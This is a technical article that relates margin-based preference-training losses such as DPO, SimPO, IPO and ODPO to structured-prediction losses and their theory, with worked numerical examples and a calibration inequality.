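# Margins in preference training and the theory of structured prediction

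## What do structured prediction and preference training have in common?

Preference training tunes a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and a loss function pushes the scores of the two responses apart. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Related methods such as SimPO and IPO differ from it in how they compute the scores or how far apart the scores have to be. Structured prediction is an older branch of machine learning that deals with models whose outputs have many interdependent parts, such as the parse tree of a sentence. From the early 2000s, researchers in this field trained such models with losses that also push scores apart, and they proved theorems about when these models do well on new data and when a low training loss means few real mistakes. A theorem from one field can be applied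 in the other only if the objects in it have counterparts there, so the comparison has to start by matching those objects.

### Outputs with many parts

A parser takes a sentence and returns a tree that divides it into phrases. *Predicting Structured Objects with Support Vector Machines* (Joachims, Hofmann and colleagues, 2009) gives other examples of structured prediction, such as aligning two protein sequences or ranking documents for a web search. The number of possible trees grows exponentially with the length of the sentence, so it is impractical to treat each tree as a separate class, as an image classifier does with cats and dogs. Even a string of eight letters has 26⁸ possible spellings, about 209 billion.

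The usual approach is to use a scoring function $s(x,y)$, which gives each pair of input $x$ and output $y$ a number, with higher numbers for better outputs. The model's answer is the output with the highest score, $\hat y = \arg\max_{y'} s(x,y')$. The margin between the correct output and another output is the correct output's score minus the other's, and it is negative when the model scores the other output higher. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2016), in *Structured Prediction Theory Based on Factor Graph Complexity*, measure the margin against the highest-scoring wrong output, so a positive margin means the model's answer is right.

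Some wrong answers are worse than others. A parse tree with one misplaced node is nearly as useful as the correct one, while a scrambled tree is useless. The task loss $L(y',y)$ measures how bad it is to give $y'$ when $y$ was right. For a sequence of labels, it can be the share of wrong labels. For text, it can be the edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. A model's risk is its average task loss on new examples, and the goal of training is to make this risk low.

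Training cannot easily aim at that goal directly. A small change in the model's parameters usually leaves the top-scoring output the same, so the task loss stays flat until a different output takes the top score, and then the loss jumps. Gradient methods get no direction from such a function, so they instead minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex function of the scores that stands in for the task loss.

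### The structured hinge loss

In 2003 Taskar, Guestrin and Koller, in *Max-Margin Markov Networks*, built the grading of mistakes into the surrogate. One of their tasks was reading handwritten words. They required the correct spelling to outscore every other spelling by an amount proportional to the number of wrong letters, so a rival with four wrong letters had to trail four times as far behind as a rival with one. Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, extended the idea to general task losses. Their method is the structural support vector machine, named after the classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. Its central condition is

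$$s(x,y) - s(x,y') \;\ge\; L(y',y) \qquad \text{for every output } y'.$$

Real data seldom allow a model to meet every such condition, so training tolerates shortfalls and minimizes them. It also penalizes large weights, because doubling all the scores doubles every margin while the task losses stay put. The largest shortfall on an example is the structured hinge loss, which Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2022), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, write in one line:

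$$\max_{y'} \big[\, L(y',y) + s(x,y') \,\big] - s(x,y).$$

The structured hinge loss is never negative, because setting $y'$ to the correct output $y$ gives zero. It is also never smaller than the task loss of the model's answer $\hat y$. Since $\hat y$ has the highest score, $s(x,\hat y) - s(x,y)$ is at least zero, so setting $y'$ to $\hat y$ gives at least $L(\hat y,y)$, and the maximum over $y'$ is at least as large. A loss of zero therefore guarantees a correct answer on that example. Above zero the guarantee is weaker, because the bound is in general far from tight, as Nowak-Vila and colleagues warn.

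To see how the loss works, suppose a question has four possible responses. A is the correct answer, B is A with a clumsy phrase, C is fluent but has a factual error, and D is nonsense.

| Response | Task loss | Score | Task loss + score − A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The model already picks A, so its task loss is zero. The structured hinge loss is still 0.3, and all of it comes from C. B's score is closest to A's, but B has a small task loss, so the required margin is only 0.1, which it meets exactly. D is the worst response, and its score is 1.5 below A's, more than the required 1.0. If the four scores could be adjusted independently, a gradient step would raise A's score, lower C's and leave B's and D's unchanged.

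The binding mistake can be an unlikely one. If D's score were 1.4, its shortfall would be 0.4 and it would replace C as the binding mistake, even though it would still have the lowest score of the four. Tsochantaridis and colleagues consider this emphasis on badly wrong but implausible outputs a drawback of the loss.

With billions of outputs, nobody can fill in such a table. Finding the row with the largest entry is called loss-augmented inference. Joachims and colleagues note that the algorithm that finds the top-scoring output can often be adapted to find this row.

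### From candidate lists to pairs

An early relative of DPO comes from machine translation. Around 2010, translation systems scored each candidate by a weighted sum of features. The dominant tuning method adjusted the weights so that the top candidate for each sentence did well on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with human translations, but this method broke down beyond a few dozen features. In *Tuning as Ranking*, Hopkins and May (2011) instead sampled pairs of candidate translations for the same sentence and trained an ordinary binary classifier to tell which was better. Because the score is linear, the model orders a pair correctly when the dot product of the weights and the difference between the feature vectors (better minus worse) is positive.

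Hopkins and May drew 5,000 pairs of translations per sentence, discarded those whose quality differed by less than 0.05, and kept the 50 with the largest differences. They said they wanted to prefer good translations to bad ones, not to tease apart small differences. On three language pairs, the method did about as well as established ones. On one Urdu–English system, it scored 18.2 on the test set, against 17.7 for the dominant method. It also handled more than 6,000 features. The task loss was used to filter the pairs, but the classifier was trained only on which translation in each pair was better, not on how much better it was.

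### Preference training

An open-ended request often has no single correct output, and no formula for how bad a given output is. Even a summary's absolute quality is hard to judge, because it combines coherence, faithfulness and brevity. People find it easier to compare two outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a language model produces two responses to a prompt $x$ and a person marks the better one as the preferred response $y_w$, leaving the other as the negative response $y_l$.

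To turn such choices into scores, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of 0.1 gives 52 percent, and a lead of 1.5 gives 82 percent. Fitting the rewards by maximum likelihood means minimizing, over the pairs in the data, the logistic loss

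$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

This loss depends only on the margin. It is about 0.69 when the margin is zero, falls towards zero as the margin grows, and rises roughly in a straight line when the pair is badly misranked.

A model trained this way is called a reward model, and by itself it writes nothing. The classical next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, tunes a language model $\pi$ to earn a high average reward. A penalty of strength $\beta$ holds it near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model from before preference training, and the measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution of this problem:

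$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big).$$

The best model reweights the reference, favoring responses with high reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over all possible responses. But one can solve the equation for the reward,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

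and the last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, is the implicit reward. Putting it into the logistic loss gives the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big) \;=\; -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \right).$$

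In DPO, the language model is its own scoring function, and one round of gradient descent on labeled pairs replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Translation researchers soon used DPO in a procedure very similar to Hopkins and May's. *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2023) samples translations from a model and ranks them by an automatic score; its simplest variant uses the best and worst translations as the DPO pair. Pairwise losses on candidate translations remain in use, for example in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026).

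### Matching the parts

A reward model is a scoring function like those used in structured prediction, and so is DPO's implicit reward. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats DPO as binary classification. The input is a prompt with two responses, the label is which response won, and the classifier is the sign of the score difference.

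Like the structured hinge loss, the logistic loss is then a surrogate. The structured hinge loss replaces the cost of the model's answer, and the logistic loss replaces the 0-1 ranking loss, as Mohri and Zhong (2026) call it in *Mind the Gap*. The ranking loss is one when the model misranks a pair and zero otherwise, so the corresponding risk is the share of new pairs that the model misranks.

Some of that risk is unavoidable. If judges split 70 to 30 on every pair, every scoring function will be wrong at least 30 percent of the time. Theorists therefore study excess risk, the difference between a model's risk and the lowest achievable risk, which depends on the functions allowed. Suppose a model errs on 35 percent of such pairs and the best model of its architecture would err on 33 percent. Its excess risk is 5 percentage points if it is compared with all functions, as Wills and colleagues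 do, but 2 points if it is compared with the best in its class, as Mohri and Zhong do. The surrogate's excess risk, the usual starting point for a guarantee about real errors, can also be measured against either baseline.

In preference training, the difference in quality between the two responses corresponds to the task loss, but most preference data record only which response is better. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* that DPO uses the order of a pair and ignores how much better the winner is. In the four-response example, with the scores read as rewards, the logistic loss is 0.64 on the pair of A and B, 0.55 on A and C, and 0.20 on A and D. The loss is largest for the clumsy phrase, which hardly matters, whereas the structured hinge loss singled out the factual error. Several later losses include the size of the difference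 as an offset, which is a margin the loss requires between the two rewards.

Bradley–Terry carries information about degree when many people judge the same pair, because a larger reward difference means more agreement among judges. But according to Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, the great majority of datasets have a single rater or publish only the aggregated verdict. Agreement is also a poor proxy for how serious an error is, since every judge may notice a spelling mistake while half of them miss a wrong drug dose.

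The most consequential difference is which wrong outputs the loss covers. The structured hinge loss takes a maximum over all of them, while a preference loss covers only the negative response in the pair. This causes most of the difficulty in applying the older theory to preference training. Suppose that training on the four responses used pairs, with each task loss as the required margin. The pair of A and B would produce a loss of zero, and so would the pair of A and D. Only the pair of A and C would reveal the shortfall of 0.3, and a negative drawn evenly from the three wrong responses is C one time in three. With billions of possible responses, zero loss on the sampled pairs leaves nearly all the conditions unchecked, so the choice of negatives matters a great deal. The preferred response is also a weaker reference point, because it was only preferred to one other response and both may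 be poor.

The substitution has a practical cause. Taskar and colleagues' handwriting model scored a spelling by summing terms that each involved two neighboring letters, so dynamic programming could search all spellings quickly. A language model's log-probability is also a sum, with one term per token (a word or piece of a word), but each term depends on all the text before it (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*), so dynamic programming can't provide the same quick search.

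Finally, a structured predictor returns its top-scoring output, while a language model usually draws each token at random from its predicted distribution. Even if the most likely token had a probability of 0.9 at every step, a 100-token response would consist entirely of the most likely tokens about three times in 100,000. In the four-response example, if the scores are log-probabilities up to a constant, the model gives A 35 percent of the time, B 32, C 26 and D 8. The top-scoring answer has a cost of 0, while sampled answers have an average cost of 0.26.

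A guarantee about a model's top-scoring response does not extend to responses sampled from the model. Suppose there is one correct response and 1,000 wrong ones, each with a task loss of 1 and a log-probability exactly 1 below that of the correct response. Every margin condition holds and the structured hinge loss is zero, yet a sampled response is wrong 99.7 percent of the time.

DPO adds a further gap because its training score depends on the ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's, while text is generated from the model's probability alone, as Chen and colleagues stress. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 1 percent and the rejected response 4 percent, and training changes these to 1.5 and 3 percent. The implicit rewards now rank the pair correctly, because the preferred response has become more likely than it was under the reference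 model and the rejected response less likely. However, the trained model is still twice as likely to generate the rejected response as the preferred one.

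## Where does the margin enter each preference loss?

Preference losses differ mainly in how they score a response, how large a margin they require, and how they penalize a margin that misses the requirement. Apart from a few extra terms, the losses below share one form:

$$\phi\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l) - \delta\big).$$

Here $s$ is the scoring function, $\delta$ is the offset and $\phi$ is the penalty. If $z$ is the margin minus the offset, the hinge penalty is $\max(0,-z)$, the logistic penalty is $\log(1+e^{-z}) = -\log\sigma(z)$, and the squared penalty is $z^2$.

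Preference training takes the hinge loss from structured prediction almost unchanged. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi et al., 2023) uses it to tune summarization models, with the plain log-probability of a summary as the score and an offset of 1.0. A pair's loss reaches zero once the preferred summary is about 2.7 times as probable as the other. A second term, $-\lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$, keeps a target summary probable, so that the model stays near its starting point without a reference model in memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the name SLiC-HF for a different loss, whose score is DPO's implicit reward.

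*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) keeps DPO's logistic penalty but replaces its score with the average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$, and adds a constant offset $\gamma$. In ODPO (Amini and colleagues), the offset varies from pair to pair and grows with the difference in quality. The loss for the reward model of Llama 2, Meta's language model, had a similar offset. Annotators rated each preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure), and pairs with stronger ratings were given larger margins. IPO uses the squared penalty.

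| Method | Score $s(x,y)$ | Penalty | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ | hinge | constant $\delta$ |
| DPO | $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ | logistic | 0 |
| SimPO | $\frac{\beta}{\lvert y \rvert} \log \pi(y \mid x)$ | logistic | constant $\gamma$ |
| ODPO | $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ | logistic | $\Delta_r$, from the quality gap |
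| Llama 2 reward model | output of a separate network | logistic | from the annotator's rating |
| IPO | $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ | squared | constant $\frac{1}{2\tau}$ |

### The offset hidden in DPO

DPO's offset is zero only because the reference model sits inside the score. Separating the logarithms, as Chen and colleagues do, rewrites the loss in the trained model's own probabilities:

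$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

The first term is $\beta$ times the margin in the model's own log-probabilities. The second term is fixed during training and acts as an offset, so DPO requires the model to favor the preferred response more strongly than the reference model does.

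This offset does not depend on task loss. If the reference model assigns a much higher probability to a dangerous answer than to a safe one, the pair gets a large negative offset, whereas the structured hinge loss would require a large positive margin.

The hidden offset does help correct for length. A response's log-probability is a sum of negative terms, so long responses score lower regardless of quality. If the reference model averages −1 per token, a 200-token winner scores 100 lower than a 100-token loser, and subtracting the reference model's gap removes most of that difference. SimPO has no reference model and divides the log-probability by length instead. When Meng and colleagues left out the division, the model produced long, repetitive text. R-DPO, which they also compared, adds an explicit offset of $\alpha(|y_l| - |y_w|)$ to DPO, which lowers the required margin when the winner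 is the longer response.

IPO and ODPO also contain the reference model, so their explicit offsets are added to the hidden one, which can be larger in magnitude. In their summarization experiment, Amini and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 and took $\Delta_r$ to be the logarithm of the difference between two human scores on a seven-point scale, which is at most $\log 6 \approx 1.8$. If the reference model assigns the worse summary 55 times the probability of the better one, a log gap of −4, the hidden offset is −2. The total offset is then −0.2 even when the two scores differ as much as possible.

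### What happens when the margin reaches the offset

The effect of an offset depends on the penalty. The table lists minus the derivative of the penalty, which measures how strongly the penalty pushes the margin wider. A negative entry means that the penalty pushes the margin narrower.

| Penalty | 2 below the offset | Just above it | 2 above | 5 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
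| Logistic | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Squared | 4 | about 0 | −4 | −10 |

With the hinge loss, a pair stops contributing to training once it meets its offset. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes the loss as encouraging a larger difference only up to the margin. Training then concentrates on pairs that still fall short, much as the structured hinge loss concentrates on the output with the largest shortfall.

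With the logistic penalty, the push declines smoothly through the offset. SimPO's push is half its maximum when the gap in log-likelihood reaches $\gamma/\beta$, and beyond that it shrinks about tenfold for every 2.3 units of margin without ever reaching zero. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) instead describes the push as lasting until the gap reaches $\gamma/\beta$.

Disagreement among judges can stop the margin from growing. If 70 of 100 judges prefer one response, DPO's loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, because a larger margin would add more loss on the 30 opposing labels than it would remove on the other 70. If all the labels agree, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. When a dataset has only one label per pair, every pair counts as unanimous, even where a second judge would have disagreed. *SLIME* (2026) recounts the resulting objection from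 Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO, that when preferences are deterministic, DPO's implicit reward tends to infinity and the penalty for moving away from the reference model becomes ineffective.

IPO starts from a different goal. It maximizes the probability that the model's response beats one from a fixed distribution, minus $\tau$ times the divergence from the reference model. A probability cannot exceed one, so the benefit of a wider gap is limited while its cost keeps rising, and the best gap is finite. The loss that follows is

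$$\left( \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^{2}.$$

Because the squared loss also penalizes margins that are too large, it keeps the model's log-ratios near the reference model's. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) points out that the minimizer of DPO's loss on a finite dataset lacks this property.

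When a share $p$ of judges prefers the first response, the margin that minimizes the IPO loss on that pair alone is $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. This is $0.2/\tau$ for a 70–30 split and $0.5/\tau$ when the judges are unanimous. With only one verdict per pair, every pair has the same target, so IPO's offset doesn't indicate how serious an error is, though it does limit overfitting.

### Task loss as the offset

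ODPO does carry that information. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big( \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \Delta_r \big), \qquad \Delta_r = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(x,y_w) - \text{score}(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, the scores come from people or an automatic measure, $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 0$ the loss is DPO's.

Structured prediction had this loss in 2010, when Gimpel and Smith introduced softmax-margin training. They took the usual log-likelihood objective for sequence models and added each output's cost to its score in the denominator:

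$$-\log \frac{e^{s(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,s(x,y') + \text{cost}(y',y)}}.$$

The worse an output is, the more the loss adds to its score, so the model has to push its real score further down. *Syntactic Scaffolds for Semantic Structures* (2018) trained a model this way to label spans of a sentence. It added the number of wrong spans to each segmentation's score and used dynamic programming to sum over the exponentially many segmentations.

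Now let the sum contain only two outputs, the correct one with cost zero and a wrong one with cost $c$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s(x,y_w)}$ gives

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l) - c)}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l) - c\big).$$

This is ODPO with the implicit reward as the score and $c$ as the offset. Costs cannot be negative, so the two losses coincide only when $\Delta_r \ge 0$, as Amini and colleagues note.

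Their experiments often break that condition, because the offset is the logarithm of the score difference, which is negative for differences below 1. In one task, they trained a model to write positive movie reviews. Reviews that the classifier judged negative scored between 0 and 0.5, and positive ones scored between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews of the same kind therefore differ by at most 0.5, which makes their offset at most −0.69. The offset is zero or more only for pairs with one review of each kind, so the loss is a softmax-margin loss only for those pairs.

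In the earlier example with four responses, using the task losses as offsets raises the logistic loss from 0.64 to 0.69 for the clumsy phrase (B), from 0.55 to 0.85 for the factual error (C) and from 0.20 to 0.47 for nonsense (D). The factual error now has the largest loss, as it did under the structured hinge loss.

The softmax-margin loss over all four responses is 1.38. It is never smaller than the structured hinge loss (0.3 here), because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is at least as large as the largest exponent. It is therefore also an upper bound on the task loss of the model's top-scoring answer. ODPO's loss does not guarantee this bound, because its sum includes only the two responses in the pair.

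Amini and colleagues also derive ODPO from random noise. Suppose a judge perceives each response's reward with independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. The difference between two noisy rewards then follows a logistic distribution centered on the true difference. The probability that this noisy difference is above zero is $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l))$, the Bradley–Terry probability. ODPO maximizes the probability that it is above $\Delta_r$, which is $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \Delta_r)$.

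The derivation treats the offset as a minimum. If the data instead recorded that one response was better by exactly $\Delta_r$, the likelihood would be the logistic density at $\Delta_r$. This density peaks when the model's margin equals $\Delta_r$, so a loss built on it would penalize margins that are too large, as IPO's loss does.

Task loss can also enter a probabilistic model in ways other than an offset. *Loss-sensitive Training of Probabilistic Conditional Random Fields* (Volkovs, Larochelle and Zemel, 2011) compared several ways to include it on a ranking benchmark, including one adapted from the bound used in structured support vector machines. An objective based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the task loss did best.

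### Offset or weight

Using the task loss as the required margin is called margin rescaling. It is a common choice in structured prediction: *Structured Learning of Tree Potentials in CRF for Image Segmentation* (2017) applied it to images, and *A New Recurrent Neural CRF for Learning Non-linear Edge Features* (2016) to word tagging, with the number of wrong tags as the margin. Tsochantaridis and colleagues also proposed slack rescaling, which requires a margin of 1 from every wrong output and multiplies the shortfall by the task loss:

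$$\max_{y'} \; L(y',y)\,\big[\,1 - \big(s(x,y) - s(x,y')\big)\big].$$

Margin rescaling and slack rescaling treat implausible bad responses differently. In the four-response example, the nonsense response D became the largest violation under margin rescaling once its score rose to 1.4. Under slack rescaling, C contributes $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ and D contributes $1.0 \times 0.4 = 0.40$, so C, the response with the factual error, is still the largest violation. If D had its original score, 1.5 below A's, and a task loss of 5, its shortfall under margin rescaling would be $5 - 1.5 = 3.5$. Under slack rescaling, D would contribute nothing because it already trails A by more than 1.

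Preference training has both versions. ODPO puts the quality gap inside the sigmoid as an offset. The scaled Bradley–Terry loss, a baseline in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), puts it outside as a weight, which amounts to showing the model strong preferences more often. LiPO-λ, a method for ranked lists described in *HPS* (2025), also multiplies each pair's logistic loss by a weight, which grows with the difference in quality and with the distance between the two responses' positions in the model's current ranking.

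An offset and a weight act more alike under a logistic penalty than under a hinge. When the margin $m$ is well above the offset, the loss $\log(1+e^{\Delta_r - m})$ is close to $e^{\Delta_r} e^{-m}$, which is about $e^{\Delta_r}$ times DPO's loss. On well-ranked pairs, ODPO's logarithmic offset therefore acts almost exactly like a weight equal to the quality gap. On badly misranked pairs, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to $m$ is already near its maximum of 1, so an offset hardly changes it, but a weight still multiplies it. A weight is therefore better than an offset for strengthening the training signal on serious errors that the model currently makes.

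Weights and offsets also lead to different final margins. If judges disagree about a pair and every label has the same weight, the weight cancels and the best margin is still the log-odds of the judges' votes. An offset moves the best margin away from the log-odds.

### Scale, temperature and offset

An offset means little without the scale of the scores. SimPO's argument to the sigmoid can be written as $\beta\,(g - \gamma/\beta)$, where $g$ is the gap in average log-probability per token, so the required gap is $\gamma/\beta$. Meng and colleagues recommend $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the required gap is 0.5 per token. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the total gap is 50, which makes the preferred response about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as probable as the other. SLiC-HF's offset of 1, the same value as $\gamma$ here,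 corresponds to a factor of 2.7. IPO with $\tau = 0.1$ has an offset of 5, so the ratio of the two probabilities has to be 148 times its value under the reference model.

The parameter $\beta$ also sets how steep the loss is around the required gap. Doubling both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ leaves the gap unchanged but makes the logistic curve twice as steep there. As $\beta$ grows at a fixed required gap, the loss divided by $\beta$ approaches the hinge. In DPO, which has no explicit offset, $\beta$ alone determines how much the log-ratio of the two responses must change to reach a given loss. A loss of 0.1 on a pair requires a margin of 2.25, which is a change of 22.5 in the log-ratio when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 225 when it is 0.01.

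Structured support vector machines guard against inflated scores by penalizing large weights. Preference losses have looser safeguards. SLiC-HF adds a likelihood term, while SimPO relies on a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of pretrained models. Meng and colleagues concede that a model trained with SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its outputs degenerate. The effect of a given offset on the model therefore depends partly on settings outside the loss.

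### Offsets from models and annotators

ODPO needs a quality score for each response, which many datasets lack. Later methods obtain a requirement for each pair in other ways.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, compute offsets from the model's current margins. Their method, γ-PO, uses the loss $-\log\sigma(m_i - \gamma_i)$, where $m_i$ is the margin on pair $i$. Before each update, it chooses the offsets to minimize

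$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \sigma(m_i - \gamma_i) \;+\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0), \qquad \gamma_i = n\, p_i\, \gamma_0.$$

Here $p$ is a probability distribution over the $n$ pairs and $p_0$ is the uniform one, so the offsets average $\gamma_0$. The method shifts offset from pairs with small margins to pairs with large ones, where a higher offset adds little loss. Take two pairs with margins 0 and 4 and an average offset of 1. Without the divergence term, the first pair would get an offset of 0 and the second an offset of 2. A large $\tau$ pulls both back towards 1. Sun and colleagues reason that a small margin often means the label is doubtful, and that the model should not fit such labels too strongly.

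Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, takes the opposite view: pairs with small margins are the informative ones. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model and records its margin $h$ on each pair. It then multiplies the DPO loss by a weight:

$$-\,w(h)\, \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad w(h) = \frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)}.$$

The coefficient $c$ is greater than 1 when $|h|$ is below a threshold and less than 1 when $|h|$ is above it. When $h$ is below the negative of that threshold, the weight is 1.

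A weight can change the best margin here because the weight depends on which response won. Suppose $h = 1$ and $c = 4$. A label that agrees with the reward model has a weight of 1.34, and a label that contradicts it has a weight of 0.07. If 73 percent of judges agree, as $h = 1$ implies, their labels get 98 percent of the total weight, and the best margin rises from 1 to 4. MADPO thus amplifies subtle preferences by giving little weight to judges who disagree with its reward model, which is risky when the reward model is wrong.

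MADPO lowers the margin on easy pairs less than its description suggests. Rho states that the best margin is $c\,h$ for every pair, but the proof covers only pairs below the threshold. Above the threshold, contradicting labels keep their full weight, and the condition in Rho's second proof gives a best margin of $\log \sigma(c\,h) + \log(1 + e^{h})$, which is at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ below $h$. With $h = 8$ and $c = 0.5$, the best margin is 7.98 rather than $c\,h = 4$.

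Chittepu and colleagues go back to annotators but do not ask them for scores, because people who agree on which response is better may still rate the two inconsistently. Instead, an annotator sees two comparisons, possibly about different prompts, and says which preference is stronger. If A beats B by more than C beats D, the margin between C and D is a lower limit for the margin between A and B. Their method, DPO-PoP, uses it as the offset:

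$$-\log \sigma\Big( m_\theta(\text{stronger}) - \mathrm{sg}\big[\mathrm{clip}_{[0,M]}\, m_{\hat\theta}(\text{weaker})\big] \Big).$$

Here $m_\theta$ is the difference in implicit reward. The operator sg blocks gradients through the offset; without it, the model could lower its loss by misranking the weaker pair. Clipping the offset to $[0, M]$ prevents the unbounded growth that had made training unstable. A slowly updated copy of the model, $\hat\theta$, computes the offset so that the offset does not change abruptly between steps.

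The offset in DPO-PoP is already in the units of the implicit reward, so, unlike ODPO, DPO-PoP doesn't require choosing a function to convert human ratings. But the offset is only as good as the model's margin on the weaker pair. If the model misranks that pair, clipping sets the offset to zero and the loss is plain DPO.

Random comparisons give stronger preferences more weight, in addition to the offset. Only the stronger preference in each comparison produces a gradient, so a preference stronger than 90 percent of the others trains the model nine times as often as one stronger than 10 percent. Chittepu and colleagues' alternative scheme compares every preference with the same number of weaker ones. This removes most of the extra weight, so strength enters the loss mainly through the offset.

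## Does a low preference loss guarantee correct rankings of pairs?

Two papers from 2026 reach different but correct answers because they compare a model's loss with different minimums. Wills and colleagues apply the standard theory of the logistic loss to DPO and find that a model ranks pairs nearly as well as possible if its loss is close enough to the minimum over all functions. Mohri and Zhong use the minimum over the model's own class, and prove that for a broad type of class, no standard surrogate loss has a useful guarantee of this kind.

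### The calibration inequality

Let $\eta$ be the probability that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ for a given prompt, and let $u$ be the model's margin, its score for $y$ minus its score for $y'$. The expected logistic loss on this pair is

$$\varphi_\eta(u) = \eta \log(1+e^{-u}) + (1-\eta)\log(1+e^{u}).$$

The expected loss on a pair is smallest when the margin $u$ equals $u^* = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the share of judges who prefer $y$. Since $u^*$ is positive exactly when the majority prefers $y$, a function that minimizes the expected loss on every pair also ranks every pair as the majority does. The loss is therefore Fisher consistent, which means that any function that minimizes it over all functions also minimizes the ranking error.

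Training never reaches the exact minimum, so a useful guarantee also has to cover models that come close to it. Wills and colleagues derive such a guarantee in four steps.

1. Let $q = \sigma(u)$ be the preference probability that the model predicts. The excess loss on the pair, $\varphi_\eta(u) - \varphi_\eta(u^*)$, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one with probability $\eta$ and one with probability $q$.
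2. A model that sides with the minority loses $|2\eta - 1|$ in accuracy on the pair. In that case $\eta$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of one half, so the loss in accuracy is at most $2|\eta - q|$.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a general bound on differences in probability, gives $|\eta - q| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The loss in accuracy on the pair is therefore at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.
4. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the square roots over all pairs is at most the square root of the average.

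The result is a calibration inequality:

$$P^* - P(f) \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\big(\mathcal{L}(f) - \mathcal{L}^*\big)}.$$

Here $P(f)$ is the model's accuracy on new judgments, and $P^*$ is the highest accuracy any function can reach. $\mathcal{L}(f)$ is the model's expected logistic loss, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest expected loss of any function of the prompt and the two responses. Wills and colleagues present the inequality as a standard result and claim only its application to DPO as new.

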